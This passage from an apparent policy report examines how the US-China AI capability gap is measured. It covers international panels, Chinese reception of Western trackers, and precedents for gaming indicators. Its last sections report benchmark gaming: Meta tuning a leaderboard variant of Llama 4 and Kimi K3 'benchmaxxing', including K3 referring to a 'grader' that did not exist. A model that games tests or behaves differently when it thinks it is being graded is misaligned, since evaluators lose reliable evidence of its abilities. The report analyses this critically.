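China took part, with Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, as its nominee on the July 2025 list. He also helped write the 2026 edition. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University, are senior advisers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, is in the writing group.

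None of the 18 companies that reviewed the draft is Chinese, although the report discusses Chinese models at length and five of the 12 language models it lists as examples come from China, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2. The Chinese government did have a nominee on the panel. The US government had none, but US developers reviewed the draft.

### What the reports say about countries

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) notes that the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report ran to nearly 300 pages and had 96 expert contributors. One section covered the global divide in AI research and reported that American developers had produced 56% of the notable general-purpose models of 2023. The 2026 edition has no such section, because the team narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. It still compares AI use across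 countries. In some, more than half of the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%.

The most useful comparison for judging China's position is between open-weight and closed models, which at the frontier are roughly Chinese and American models respectively. In the second of two updates between editions, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that open-weight models lagged the leading closed ones by less than a year and that the gap had shortened. The 2026 edition also puts the lag at "less than one year" and describes Chinese developers as particularly important suppliers of open-weight models.

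However, a chart caption in the same chapter gives the lag as "approximately one year". The difference is small, but two governments arguing about a lag of a few months could each quote the version that supports their position.

Few people would dispute "less than one year," because it fits almost every estimate, including DeepSeek's and CAISI's. A group that must agree on its wording tends to choose ranges wide enough to include every member's estimate. Choosing a wide range is honest when the evidence is mixed, but it gives officials little help with the question they disagree about.

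The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. Epoch AI has since found an average lag of four months from January 2026, so the estimate of "approximately one year" was probably out of date within months of publication.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) knew that annual reports were too slow. In the foreword to the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, they wrote that significant changes can occur within months or even weeks. They published that update in October 2025, nine months after the first full report, and the second a month later. Updates like these could include a lag in months if the team published them on a fixed schedule.

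### One database behind several reports

Many of these figures come from Epoch AI. The chart with the "approximately one year" caption uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which then combined 39 benchmarks. The second 2025 update cites Epoch and Stanford University's AI Index for its claim that the lag is under a year. The first update takes its chart of scores on software problems from Epoch and its chart for a very difficult exam from the company Scale AI.

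The International AI Safety Report also shares contributors with Epoch and Stanford. Anson Ho of Epoch is in the 2026 writing group, and Nestor Maslej, a co-author of Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool and its AI Index, is one of the report's four core writers. This overlap makes the report a weak check on Epoch or Stanford, although recruiting the people who know the data best makes sense and nothing suggests that either writer slanted a figure.

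An Epoch article, the AI Safety Report and a newspaper quoting the report may all give the same lag, but Epoch measured it once and the other two repeated it. A Chinese official who saw all three might count them as separate confirmations. If Epoch had made a mistake, all three figures would be wrong. The lags from CAISI and UK AISI are better evidence because those bodies ran their own tests.

### The UN's scientific panel

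The UN General Assembly created the Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Fudan University explains that the panel gathers the scientific evidence and governments discuss policy in the Dialogue. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years from 12 February, according to IISD's *UN Secretary General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

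Two members are from the United States, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two are from China, Haitao Song and Jian Wang. All members serve in a personal capacity, so none of the four speaks for a government.

The UN General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, which is consistent with the US rejection of centralised international control of AI at the Security Council five months earlier. By contrast, China's state news agency, Xinhua, covered the panel's first report at length when it was published, in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

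The panel presented that report on 6 July 2026 in Geneva, at the first session of the Dialogue, to which the UN had invited all 193 member states. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) discusses the meeting alongside two others that summer. The heads of AI companies had joined G7 leaders at Évian, France, and China was preparing its World AI Conference. The next session of the Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

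In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) compares countries more directly than the AI Safety Report does:

| In 2025 | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |

American institutions produced 55% of the notable models and Chinese institutions 33%. If these counts are comparable with Stanford's for 2023, the American lead in notable models has fallen from about four to one to less than two to one. But "notable" covers many models far from the frontier, so the count is weak evidence of which country has the best model.

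The shares of computing power are identical to those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the study based on Epoch's data, which also covered 500 systems. They almost certainly come from it, so they share its low coverage and its probable undercount of China. The panel's main text refers to the 500 largest "known" clusters, which hints that the data are incomplete. The executive summary omits that word and describes the same figures as shares of "the world's top 500 AI supercomputers". Officials who read only the summary would not learn that most of the world's computing power is missing from the comparison.

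The panel also credits Epoch as the source for its chart of test scores. The counts of notable models probably come from Epoch too, since Stanford's AI Index takes its counts from Epoch's database. The panel of 40 scientists from around the world lends these figures its authority, but it has not repeated any of the measurements.

The UN panel and the AI Safety Report are not fully independent of each other either. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are members of the UN panel and senior advisers to the report. Balaraman Ravindran, also a member of the UN panel, is India's nominee to the report's advisory panel.

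Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. This is one outlet's investigation, and a conflict of interest doesn't show that any finding is wrong. Some members also work for American technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists one who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya and another who leads research at Google DeepMind. A government that wanted to reject an unwelcome figure from the panel could cite these ties.

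### What line-by-line approval does for the IPCC

Governments do not approve the text of the AI Safety Report or of the UN AI panel's reports. The chair and writers decide what goes into the AI Safety Report. The UN panel's 40 members need only a "broad consensus", and no member has to agree with every point. At the IPCC, governments do approve the text, at least for the summaries.

Two UN bodies founded the IPCC in 1988. Its volunteer scientists write reports that can run to thousands of pages, and governments and outside experts comment on the drafts. The scientists also write a much shorter summary for policymakers. Delegates from the member governments then meet the scientists, usually for a week or more, and go through the summary line by line until nobody objects. The scientists can refuse any wording that the full report doesn't support. Governments accept the full report as a whole.

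Once a government has approved a scientific summary, it is hard for that government to dismiss the science later. In August 2021 delegates of 195 governments, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, approved a summary that called human influence on warming "unequivocal". Those governments can still disagree about what to do, but they have accepted the finding. An AI indicator approved in the same way would almost by definition be a shared one.

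Governments that approve the wording of a scientific report can still decline to endorse it later, or leave the body that produced it. In October 2018 the IPCC's members approved a summary on 1.5 °C of warming. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. In January 2026, after the United States had taken part in approving IPCC summaries for decades, President Trump ordered it to leave the panel.

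The procedure is also slow. Governments agreed on the outline of the 2021 report in September 2017, almost four years before it came out. The scientists could not add papers accepted after January 2021, so the evidence was at least six months old at publication. That delay hardly matters for climate, which changes over decades, but it would matter a great deal for AI. If CAISI's ratings of the best American models kept rising as fast as they did between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a six-month delay would leave the American figure about 350 points too low, which is three quarters of the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4. The gap between American and Chinese models would usually change less, because Chinese models improve too.

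Governments that must approve a summary can also remove the kind of comparison that a table of national indicators would contain. In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve an IPCC summary on cutting emissions. The scientists' draft included charts showing emissions by countries' income group. Several developing countries objected, partly because negotiators were working on a new climate treaty and the groupings might suggest which countries should take on new duties. The delegates took the charts out of the summary, though they stayed in the full report. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly that the delegates had also cut almost 75% of the summary's text on that subject.

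The charts were unwelcome in Berlin because of how other governments might use them, and nobody had to show that they were inaccurate. A table of national AI capability would invite the same objection, since the United States already uses estimates of Chinese computing power to decide on export controls.

### A yearly table and its likely critics

The UN panel is better suited to publishing a table of national indicators. It has already published national figures, it plans to update its report during the year, and its members include scientists from both countries. The AI Safety Report has more experience and has already published between editions, but a British government body that also tests Chinese models helps run it.

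Neither has the support of both the US and Chinese governments. That rules out formal approval for now, but a shared indicator doesn't strictly need formal approval. American officials could use the UN panel's figure for computing power in talks with Beijing without accepting that the UN should govern AI, much as people use SIPRI's military figures without joining anything. The obstacle is that they would be citing a body their government voted against.

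Some rows would be much easier to publish than others:

| Possible row | How often it needs updating | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI by people and firms | Yearly | Surveys define "use" differently |
| Notable models, by developer's country | Yearly | Someone has to judge what is notable |
| Computing power in each country | Yearly | China's figure could guide export controls |
| Capability lag in months | Every few months | The choice of tests changes the answer |

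Use of AI is the safest indicator to publish, because neither country has much to fear from it. The capability lag would do the most to correct misperception, but it would also cause the fiercest arguments, and an annual report would be least useful for it. A panel could print estimates of the lag from CAISI, Epoch and a Chinese institute side by side, with the tests each one used. The resulting range, perhaps two to eight months, would be less satisfying than one number but harder for either government to reject outright.

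China supports the panel but would have reasons to object to a table by country. One is that such a table could not avoid the question of Taiwan's status. The text of the preliminary report avoids it in listing the companies that dominate parts of the chip supply chain, placing Nvidia "in the United States" but the Taiwanese company TSMC "in East Asia".

Companies could also object. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, according to the panel, so the table would depend on information they can withhold. Many other countries might find the exercise irrelevant. The panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Their governments may care more about whether AI works in their languages than about the gap in months between Chinese and American AI.

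Panel members might hesitate too. Bengio, speaking as a researcher, told Transformer in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that countries have a rational interest in an agreement in which each side follows some rules. A table that newspapers read as a league table could make such an agreement harder to reach, and scientists who joined to assess evidence may not want to judge a competition between countries.

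The IPCC's work on national emissions is a more modest model. An IPCC task force writes the methods for counting greenhouse gases, and governments use them to report their own emissions to the UN. The IPCC does not rank countries or negotiate their totals. The UN panel on AI could likewise write rules for what counts as an AI chip, how many older chips equal a newer one, and which country a rented data centre belongs to. Its two American and two Chinese members could draft these rules without agreeing on which country is ahead.

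Each government could then fill in its own row. The panel could print an outside estimate beside the government's figures, with a margin of error, and print only the estimate if a government sent nothing. A government that disliked the outside estimate would have a reason to supply better data.

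## How Chinese institutions receive Western trackers

A UN table that printed an outside estimate beside each government's own figures would work only if both governments took the estimate seriously. Chinese newspapers, think tanks and officials already quote Western figures on AI, and the figures they choose give some indication of what Beijing might accept. The most informative cases are those in which a Chinese institution repeats a figure that puts China behind, because it could repeat a flattering one without taking it seriously.

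### What the Chinese press took from Stanford's index

Stanford published its 2026 AI Index on 13 April, and Chinese state media covered it within days. Xinhua's *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026) opened with the measures on which China ranks first, and reported further down that the United States produces more top models and outspends every other country. *Report affirms China's AI rise* (Cheng, 2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, went further and called the index a sign of the end of "a long-assumed US lead".

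The fullest account, *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), came from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a think tank at Fudan University in Shanghai. It includes several American leads that the two news articles left out or mentioned only briefly.

| Stanford's finding | Xinhua | Cheng | The Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best models | "Narrowing", no figure | 2.7% | 2.7% |
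| More top models from the US | Yes, no figure | 50 to 30 | 50 to 30 |
| Higher US spending | Yes, no figure | 23-fold | 23-fold |
| More influential US patents | Yes | No | Yes |
| More than ten times as many US data centres as any other country | No | No | Yes |

All three reported American leads that a propagandist would have left out, and their slant is mostly in what they emphasize. Cheng reported that China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 but did not mention that American patents attract more than half of later citations, which CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* included in its coverage of the same index.

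Cheng also quoted Treasury Secretary Bessent's estimate that the American lead might be only three to six months, and treated it as an American admission. This is a rare case of a Chinese state newspaper repeating with approval an American cabinet member's estimate of the lag in months. The newspaper probably did so because the number was small.

Commercial outlets used the trackers in much the same way. Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) led with the closing gap. The trade site Laoyaoba had reported the previous year's Stanford figures, including a narrowing of the gap from 17.5 points to 0.3 on one benchmark. It also quoted Artificial Analysis, which it called an independent evaluator, on how close DeepSeek's R1 had come to OpenAI's o1.

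The 2.7% figure comes from Arena, formerly LMArena, an American website that ranks models by having users vote between pairs of answers. The Center names Arena as the source, while Cheng gives only the number.

### Officials and companies

Chinese ministries say much less about particular trackers. On 8 May 2026 a reporter asked the foreign ministry about Time magazine's list of the ten most influential AI companies, which included ByteDance, Alibaba and Zhipu. The spokesman, Lin Jian, replied that Chinese companies often appear in major international AI rankings and that this reflects the country's progress in innovation, according to CGTN's *Chinese AI firms' rise reflects innovation progress* (2026). He was endorsing foreign rankings in general, in response to a question about one that reflected well on China. Time's list also measures influence, which is a poor guide to capability.

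Moonshot AI was more candid about its own product. Gizmodo's *China Just Dropped Another Bomb on America's Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reported that when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, it acknowledged that the model still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, though its internal tests put K3 close to both on several tasks. Moonshot conceded this before any government had tested K3, despite its commercial interest in claiming parity.

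China Daily's *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026) appeared on 20 July. Four days later, Shen's article in the South China Morning Post reported a much less flattering cybersecurity result from British and American government testers, with the low score directly under the headline. Alibaba bought that newspaper in 2016 and is also an investor in Moonshot, which develops Kimi. But coverage in an English-language Hong Kong newspaper is weak evidence of what mainland state media would print.

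### Why CAISI is a poor common source

Beijing's strongest public statements that summer responded to a different American accusation. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, or training K3 on Fable's answers. Lin replied the next day that Chinese AI came from "self-reliance" and that China opposed "politicizing and instrumentalizing" trade and technology (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*). Neither this reply nor those in September disputed a test score, and a direct official response to CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek or Kimi is hard to find. Officials may be silent because they think the scores are roughly right, or because they don't want to draw attention to them.

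CAISI's mandate would make it a bad common source even if its method were perfect. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented its first DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". The phrase matches CAISI's mandate. CAISI lists the capabilities of "adversary AI systems" among the things it must assess, and describes itself as part of an effort to advance American leadership. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the word "adversary". A Chinese official who cited a CAISI score in talks would be relying on an office whose instructions describe her country's AI as an adversary's.

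CAISI also has to look for security weaknesses in adversaries' systems, so it published the capability scores together with findings that DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack. A Chinese institution can't easily accept the scores in such a report publicly while ignoring the security findings.

The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, can also put companies on its trade blacklist. After K3's release, Bessent threatened to sanction and blacklist Chinese companies that copied American models, according to The Insider, a Russian news site relaying Reuters. A Chinese company that showed CAISI that its model deserved a higher score might therefore strengthen the case for punishing it.

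Suppose the roles were reversed, and a Chinese ministry that could ban American companies ordered its own institute to assess "hostile American AI". If the minister then announced that Chinese AI dominates, few American officials would use the institute's figures, even if it had copied CAISI's method exactly.

### Indices made in China

Chinese institutions also produce their own rankings, and the best known put the United States first. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), a state institute, compiles the Global AI Innovation Index with Peking University. The 2026 edition scores 46 countries on 41 measures, grouped under basic support, resources and environment, research, industry, and international cooperation. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (Liu Yin 刘垠, 2026), an article in the official Science and Technology Daily, reports that the United States scored 78.44,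 "far ahead" of China's 60.49. China came second in all five categories.

ISTIC's researchers admitted that China has less computing power and fewer highly cited papers at top conferences than the United States, and that the gap in venture capital has widened. They also put the United States ahead in coding, agents and mathematical reasoning. CAISI rated China higher in mathematics, finding DeepSeek V4 about level with the best American models, but ISTIC was mostly describing 2025 and CAISI tested V4 in April 2026.

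The closest Western counterpart is Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. The two agree on first and second place but disagree about the trend.

| Index | Year of data | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 2023 | 70.06 | 40.17 | 29.89 |
| Stanford | 2024 | 78.60 | 36.95 | 41.65 |
| ISTIC | 2023 | – | – | 22.02 |
| ISTIC | 2024 | 77.97 | 58.01 | 19.96 |
| ISTIC | 2025 | 78.44 | 60.49 | 17.95 |

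Between 2023 and 2024 the gap grew by about 12 points in Stanford's scores but shrank by two in ISTIC's, though points on the two scales aren't equivalent. Stanford changed its measures between editions, which may explain part of the difference. For 2024, Stanford ranked India third, while ISTIC ranked Britain third, according to The Standard's *The US China AI gap narrows a new study shows*.

The Center at Fudan published its *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* (2026) on 17 July 2026, the same day ISTIC published its index. The Fudan index gives the United States 77.5 and China 71.4, with France third at 57.6. China Daily reported the result under the headline *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) and quoted Fudan's president saying that the central and Shanghai governments back the Center.

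The full Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）*, explains how the Center reached these scores. The index weights capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability equally, then divides each quarter equally among its parts. Capability has three parts, and the number of frontier models is one of four measures in one of them, so it counts for 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/4, or about 2% of the total. A country's leadership of multilateral initiatives for developing countries counts for about 3%. The United States scores 95.9 on capability, and China does best on inclusiveness.

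The Center chose this design deliberately, arguing that Western tools focus on technical and economic strength because rich countries are ahead there, while most countries care more about whether AI is affordable and available to them. That is a fair objection to treating Stanford's score as a measure of how well a country is doing with AI, but it doesn't apply to the underlying data, which the Center also uses. Four of its 37 measures rely on Epoch AI and three on the 2025 AI Index, and it calls databases like Epoch's and the OECD's authoritative.

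One of the Epoch measures is the computing power of known chip clusters. Epoch's cluster data probably undercount China, and Epoch withholds the names of Chinese systems, yet a government-backed Chinese think tank added up the data and published the result. This is stronger evidence of acceptance than a newspaper quotation. The Center took logarithms before scaling, which softened the effect on China's score. If the United States has 75% of the computing power, China 15% and the lowest country 0.01% (the last figure is invented), China scores about 20 out of 100 on the raw numbers and 82 on the logarithms.

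A third index, AGILE, comes from a team led by Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the International AI Safety Report's panel. The Center describes the 2025 edition as a tool for diagnosing how mature a country's AI governance is. It covers 40 countries under four headings (level of development, governance environment, governance tools and results) and tracks AI incidents. Like the Center's own index, it would be of little use for measuring a gap of several months between models.

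### American doubts about Chinese figures

American officials object most loudly to how Chinese models achieve their scores. Anthropic said in February that it had traced more than 3.4 million exchanges with its models to Moonshot, some through hundreds of fake accounts, according to The Insider. In a September advisory, the US government accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of distilling American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", Associated Press (2026) reported. If these accusations are correct, some of China's apparent progress comes from American models.

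China's commerce ministry called distillation a common practice and said the US accusations reflected American "anxiety and double standards". The foreign ministry called them smears, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Moonshot credits architectural changes for its model's performance. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that some researchers thought the public evidence was lacking.

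Much of this dispute doesn't affect an indicator of current capability, because a sound test measures what a model can do whether or not it was distilled. Distillation matters for forecasts because, if Chinese developers need American models to learn from, the lag would probably grow once American companies cut off access. A trend line through past scores would then be too optimistic about China.

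Americans also have reason to distrust the measures Chinese sources choose. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) put China first with 40% of the 3,755 large models released worldwide. Axios' *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025) reported that Stanford, which counted only notable models, found 40 American and 15 Chinese ones for 2024. Both counts could be correct, but a country can raise the first count by releasing hundreds of minor models, so it is nearly useless for judging the frontier.

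ISTIC's claim about efficiency has a similar weakness. It divided each model's score on an intelligence index by its training compute and found leading Chinese models 30.4% more efficient on average than American ones. That ratio favours small models. A model that scored 45 on one unit of compute would look more than twice as efficient as one that scored 60 on three, though the second is more capable. Outside estimates of training compute are also often uncertain by a factor of three or more, so they are unlikely to support a figure as precise as 30.4%.

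The Fudan index also has weaknesses. China ranks first on 12 of its 37 measures, including the volume of data and the number of connected devices. The Center estimated both by using other variables to divide regional totals among countries, so those two first places depend partly on its assumptions. The Center also says that the index's four headings match principles the Chinese government promotes. An American reader could reasonably suspect that China's good marks result from the choice of headings, although the United States still ranked first overall.

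Investment is the one area in which the doubts work in China's favour. Stanford's index put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025 and China's at $12.4 billion. The Center cites a footnote in the same index, which estimates that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly, that is less than $8 billion a year, and adding it to the Chinese figure would cut the ratio of American to Chinese investment from 23 to about 14. The ratio would be lower if most of the money came in the later years. American analysts who worry about underestimating China have as much reason to want this correction as the Center does.

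### What makes a source acceptable

No Chinese ministry has published criteria for trusting a foreign tracker, so the conditions for trust have to be inferred from individual cases. The best-supported condition is open data. The Center built its index from databases that anyone can examine, and used them even where they favoured the United States. It is reasonable to infer that the Center chose these databases because they were open, since it could not have reused CAISI's private tests.

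A tracker's distance from export controls may also explain how Chinese institutions receive it. Stanford, Epoch and Time are all American, so nationality alone doesn't disqualify a source. CAISI differs from them because it is a government office, is linked to sanctions and publishes less flattering results. We can't fully separate these explanations using the available cases. The Center's use of unflattering data suggests that government status and the link to sanctions matter more than the results, but this is also an inference.

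There is less evidence that Chinese co-authors make a tracker more acceptable. When the Center described the AI Index's steering committee, it named experts from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the OECD and didn't object to the absence of Chinese institutions. Chinese institutions will evidently quote a tracker that has no Chinese participants. Chinese participation or a neutral host might still matter if officials had to defend a number in negotiations. The foreign ministry's wish for a central UN role, reported by Yeni Şafak, concerns AI governance and doesn't mention statistics. Acceptance could also depend on how a tracker treats Taiwan, judging by China's withdrawal from the UN arms register.

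Other evidence shows more directly that Chinese researchers want to work on measurement itself. The Center thinks that finding objective ways to assess frontier models is one of the few subjects on which China, the United States and Europe could reach substantial agreement, because all three find it hard. It suggests continuous testing and joint audits by several agencies. Xiao, at Tsinghua University, proposes technical exchanges on safety evaluation and talks on terminology, which would fit well with Liu Chong's common vocabulary of risk.

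Artificial Analysis and model download counts already have readers in both China and the United States. Artificial Analysis appears in Laoyaoba's coverage and in a chart in the written testimony that Kyle Chan of Brookings gave a congressional committee in April 2026. China's industry ministry announced in July that the country's open-source models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). CAISI's 2025 evaluation reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since that January. The ministry presented downloads as an achievement, while CAISI treated them as a warning. Downloads measure use rather than capability, however, and one automated system can download the same model thousands of times.

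## Gaming and selective disclosure when indicators carry weight

Download counts are easy to inflate, but few people bother to distort a figure until something depends on it. Much depended on Doing Business, an annual World Bank report that ranked nearly 190 economies by how quickly and cheaply firms could comply with local regulations. In October 2017, Bank staff altered China's data to raise its rank. This is the closest documented precedent for the distortion of a shared AI indicator. An international body produced the ranking, Chinese officials cared about the result, and the Bank wanted something from China at the time.

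### How China kept 78th place

The Bank later hired the American law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) give the fullest account in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. They reviewed about 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

China had ranked 78th in the previous edition, and from May 2017 its officials complained that this ignored their reforms. The Bank was asking member governments for more capital and expected China to play a key part. The draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th because its rules had improved less than those of countries near it in the ranking.

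Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's. China would have risen to 70th, but the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rejected the idea for political reasons. The team then considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of averaging the two, but the same rule would also have raised some of China's peers. Finally, a small group searched China's data for points that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. They changed three data points, on starting a business, legal rights in lending, and paying taxes. China's score rose by less than one point, which moved it up seven places, back to 78th.

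Readers had little chance of noticing these changes. One gave China more credit for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, so the higher score was defensible. No other country had a similar law, so no other country's score changed.

The lawyers did not accuse Chinese officials of anything improper, and they found no proof that Kim had ordered the changes. Georgieva, who by 2021 was head of the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations", according to *World Bank kills business climate report after ethics probe* (2021). The lawyers attributed the pressure to managers inside the Bank who did not want to anger China during the negotiations. An AI indicator producer that relied on money from Washington or Beijing could feel the same pressure even if neither government asked for anything.

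In the 2020 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business report, staff raised Saudi Arabia's score so that it would overtake Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries. According to one manager, Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report and by then the director in charge, thought Jordan would not look credible in first place while it was under economic and social strain. A team member had already checked Jordan's data and found it correct. The Bank was also selling Saudi Arabia advice, some of it on the rules that the report measured. The staff of an AI tracker might be similarly tempted to change a result that put an unexpected country first.

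Employees reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, after Djankov had left. Many had feared he would retaliate. That August the Bank suspended publication and ordered an audit (World Bank, *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement*, 2020). In September 2021 it announced that it was ending the report (World Bank, 2021).

### What governments do when someone ranks them

Governments had been working hard on their Doing Business rank for years, mostly by legitimate means. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) reports that more than 50 countries had set up committees that used the Doing Business measures to plan reforms. It counts every reform and compares these countries with the rest between 2007 and 2014.

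| | Countries with a committee | Countries without |
|---|---|---|
| Reforms per year | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Change in rank over the period | Up 11 places | Down 13 places |
| Places gained per reform | 1.03 | 0.55 |

The last row suggests that the committees picked reforms for their effect on the ranking. The comparison cannot prove this, since governments more eager to rise in the ranking were presumably also more likely to set up a committee.

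Doshi and colleagues also tested whether publishing the ranking had an effect of its own. The Bank had put data online since 2002 but ranked all the countries only from 2006. Across 134 countries, they looked for a break in 2006 in four measures of how hard it was to start a business. After they allowed for the existing downward trend, only two measures showed a break. The number of procedures fell by about 2% and the cost by about 5%, and neither change was statistically significant at the 5% level. The ranking came in gradually, which makes a break hard to find, but these results alone are weak evidence that it had an effect.

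Their experiment is stronger. They gave 150 American investment professionals the same four economic facts about India, which was not named. One group also read that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, another read that it ranked 130th, and a third was given no rank. On a seven-point scale of how likely they were to recommend investing, those who saw 130th scored about one point lower than either of the other groups. Those who saw 30th were no more likely to recommend investing than those who saw no rank.

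If this holds outside the experiment, a bad rank hurts a country more than a good one helps it. A government that expects to do badly may therefore prefer no published ranking, and Doshi and colleagues mention a Chinese-led effort to remove the rankings from Doing Business. China might accept a shared table of AI data more readily than a ranking based on the same data.

Efforts to raise a rank can also improve a score without improving what it is meant to measure. Doing Business mostly scored laws as written. Doshi and colleagues cite a study that compared those scores with firms' answers to the World Bank's own surveys and found the two largely unrelated. Some firms in low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked ones. AI developers can similarly raise a score by tuning a model to the test.

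### Twenty-seven entries in one contest

Arena, the source of Stanford's figure of a 2.7% American lead, scores models by visitors' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million contests between pairs of models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on Arena's separate image ranking. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

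Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. Every score includes some luck, and the highest is likely to be one of the luckiest. Suppose a company enters 27 identical models, each with a margin of error of ±21 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the models' true level. On a score of 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, so inflating only the trailing side's score this way could hide half the gap.

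Singh and colleagues checked this on the real site by secretly entering the same model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other companies' models between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059.

LMArena, as the site's operator was then called, argued in a rebuttal, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, that the margins of error of the identical copies overlapped. A difference of 17 points is about what chance would produce. LMArena also estimated that luck inflates a score by only about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and that this inflation falls towards zero as new votes arrive after release. The estimate is lower than the 20 points above probably because it assumes more votes for each model. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but they report about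 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the size of these gains depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary.

Both sides had an interest in the answer, since several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a Canadian company that competes on Arena, and LMArena was defending its product. The argument about luck is arithmetic and hard to dispute, but LMArena is probably right that luck matters less once a model has been public for a while.

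The data companies get from the contests may matter for longer. A developer whose model appears on Arena sees the questions people ask it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that the test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it is weak evidence of how people would vote. If the advantage is real, it would usually help the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

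### Llama 4 and Kimi K3

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 caused more trouble than the private tests did. In an announcement that the programmer Willison reproduced on his blog, Meta advertised an LMArena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, which put it in second place. The downloadable version ranked 32nd on the same leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

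LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. It said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate allegation that the company had trained on test questions. The gap of 30 places overstates the difference in scores because, as The Decoder noted, neighbouring models' scores often differed only marginally. People found the discrepancy within days because they could run the model themselves. If Meta had kept it closed, they would have had much less evidence.

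Doubts about Moonshot's Kimi K3 are harder to settle. Clark wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 465*, that K3 had some brittleness that looked to him like "benchmaxxing", which means tuning a model for well-known tests at the expense of its general ability. His company, Anthropic, competes with Moonshot. The software company LatchBio ran K3 on its own biology tests and, in *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, placed it close to Claude Opus 4.6. LatchBio also read through 2,544 test runs and found that K3 constantly referred to a "grader", even when there wasn't one.

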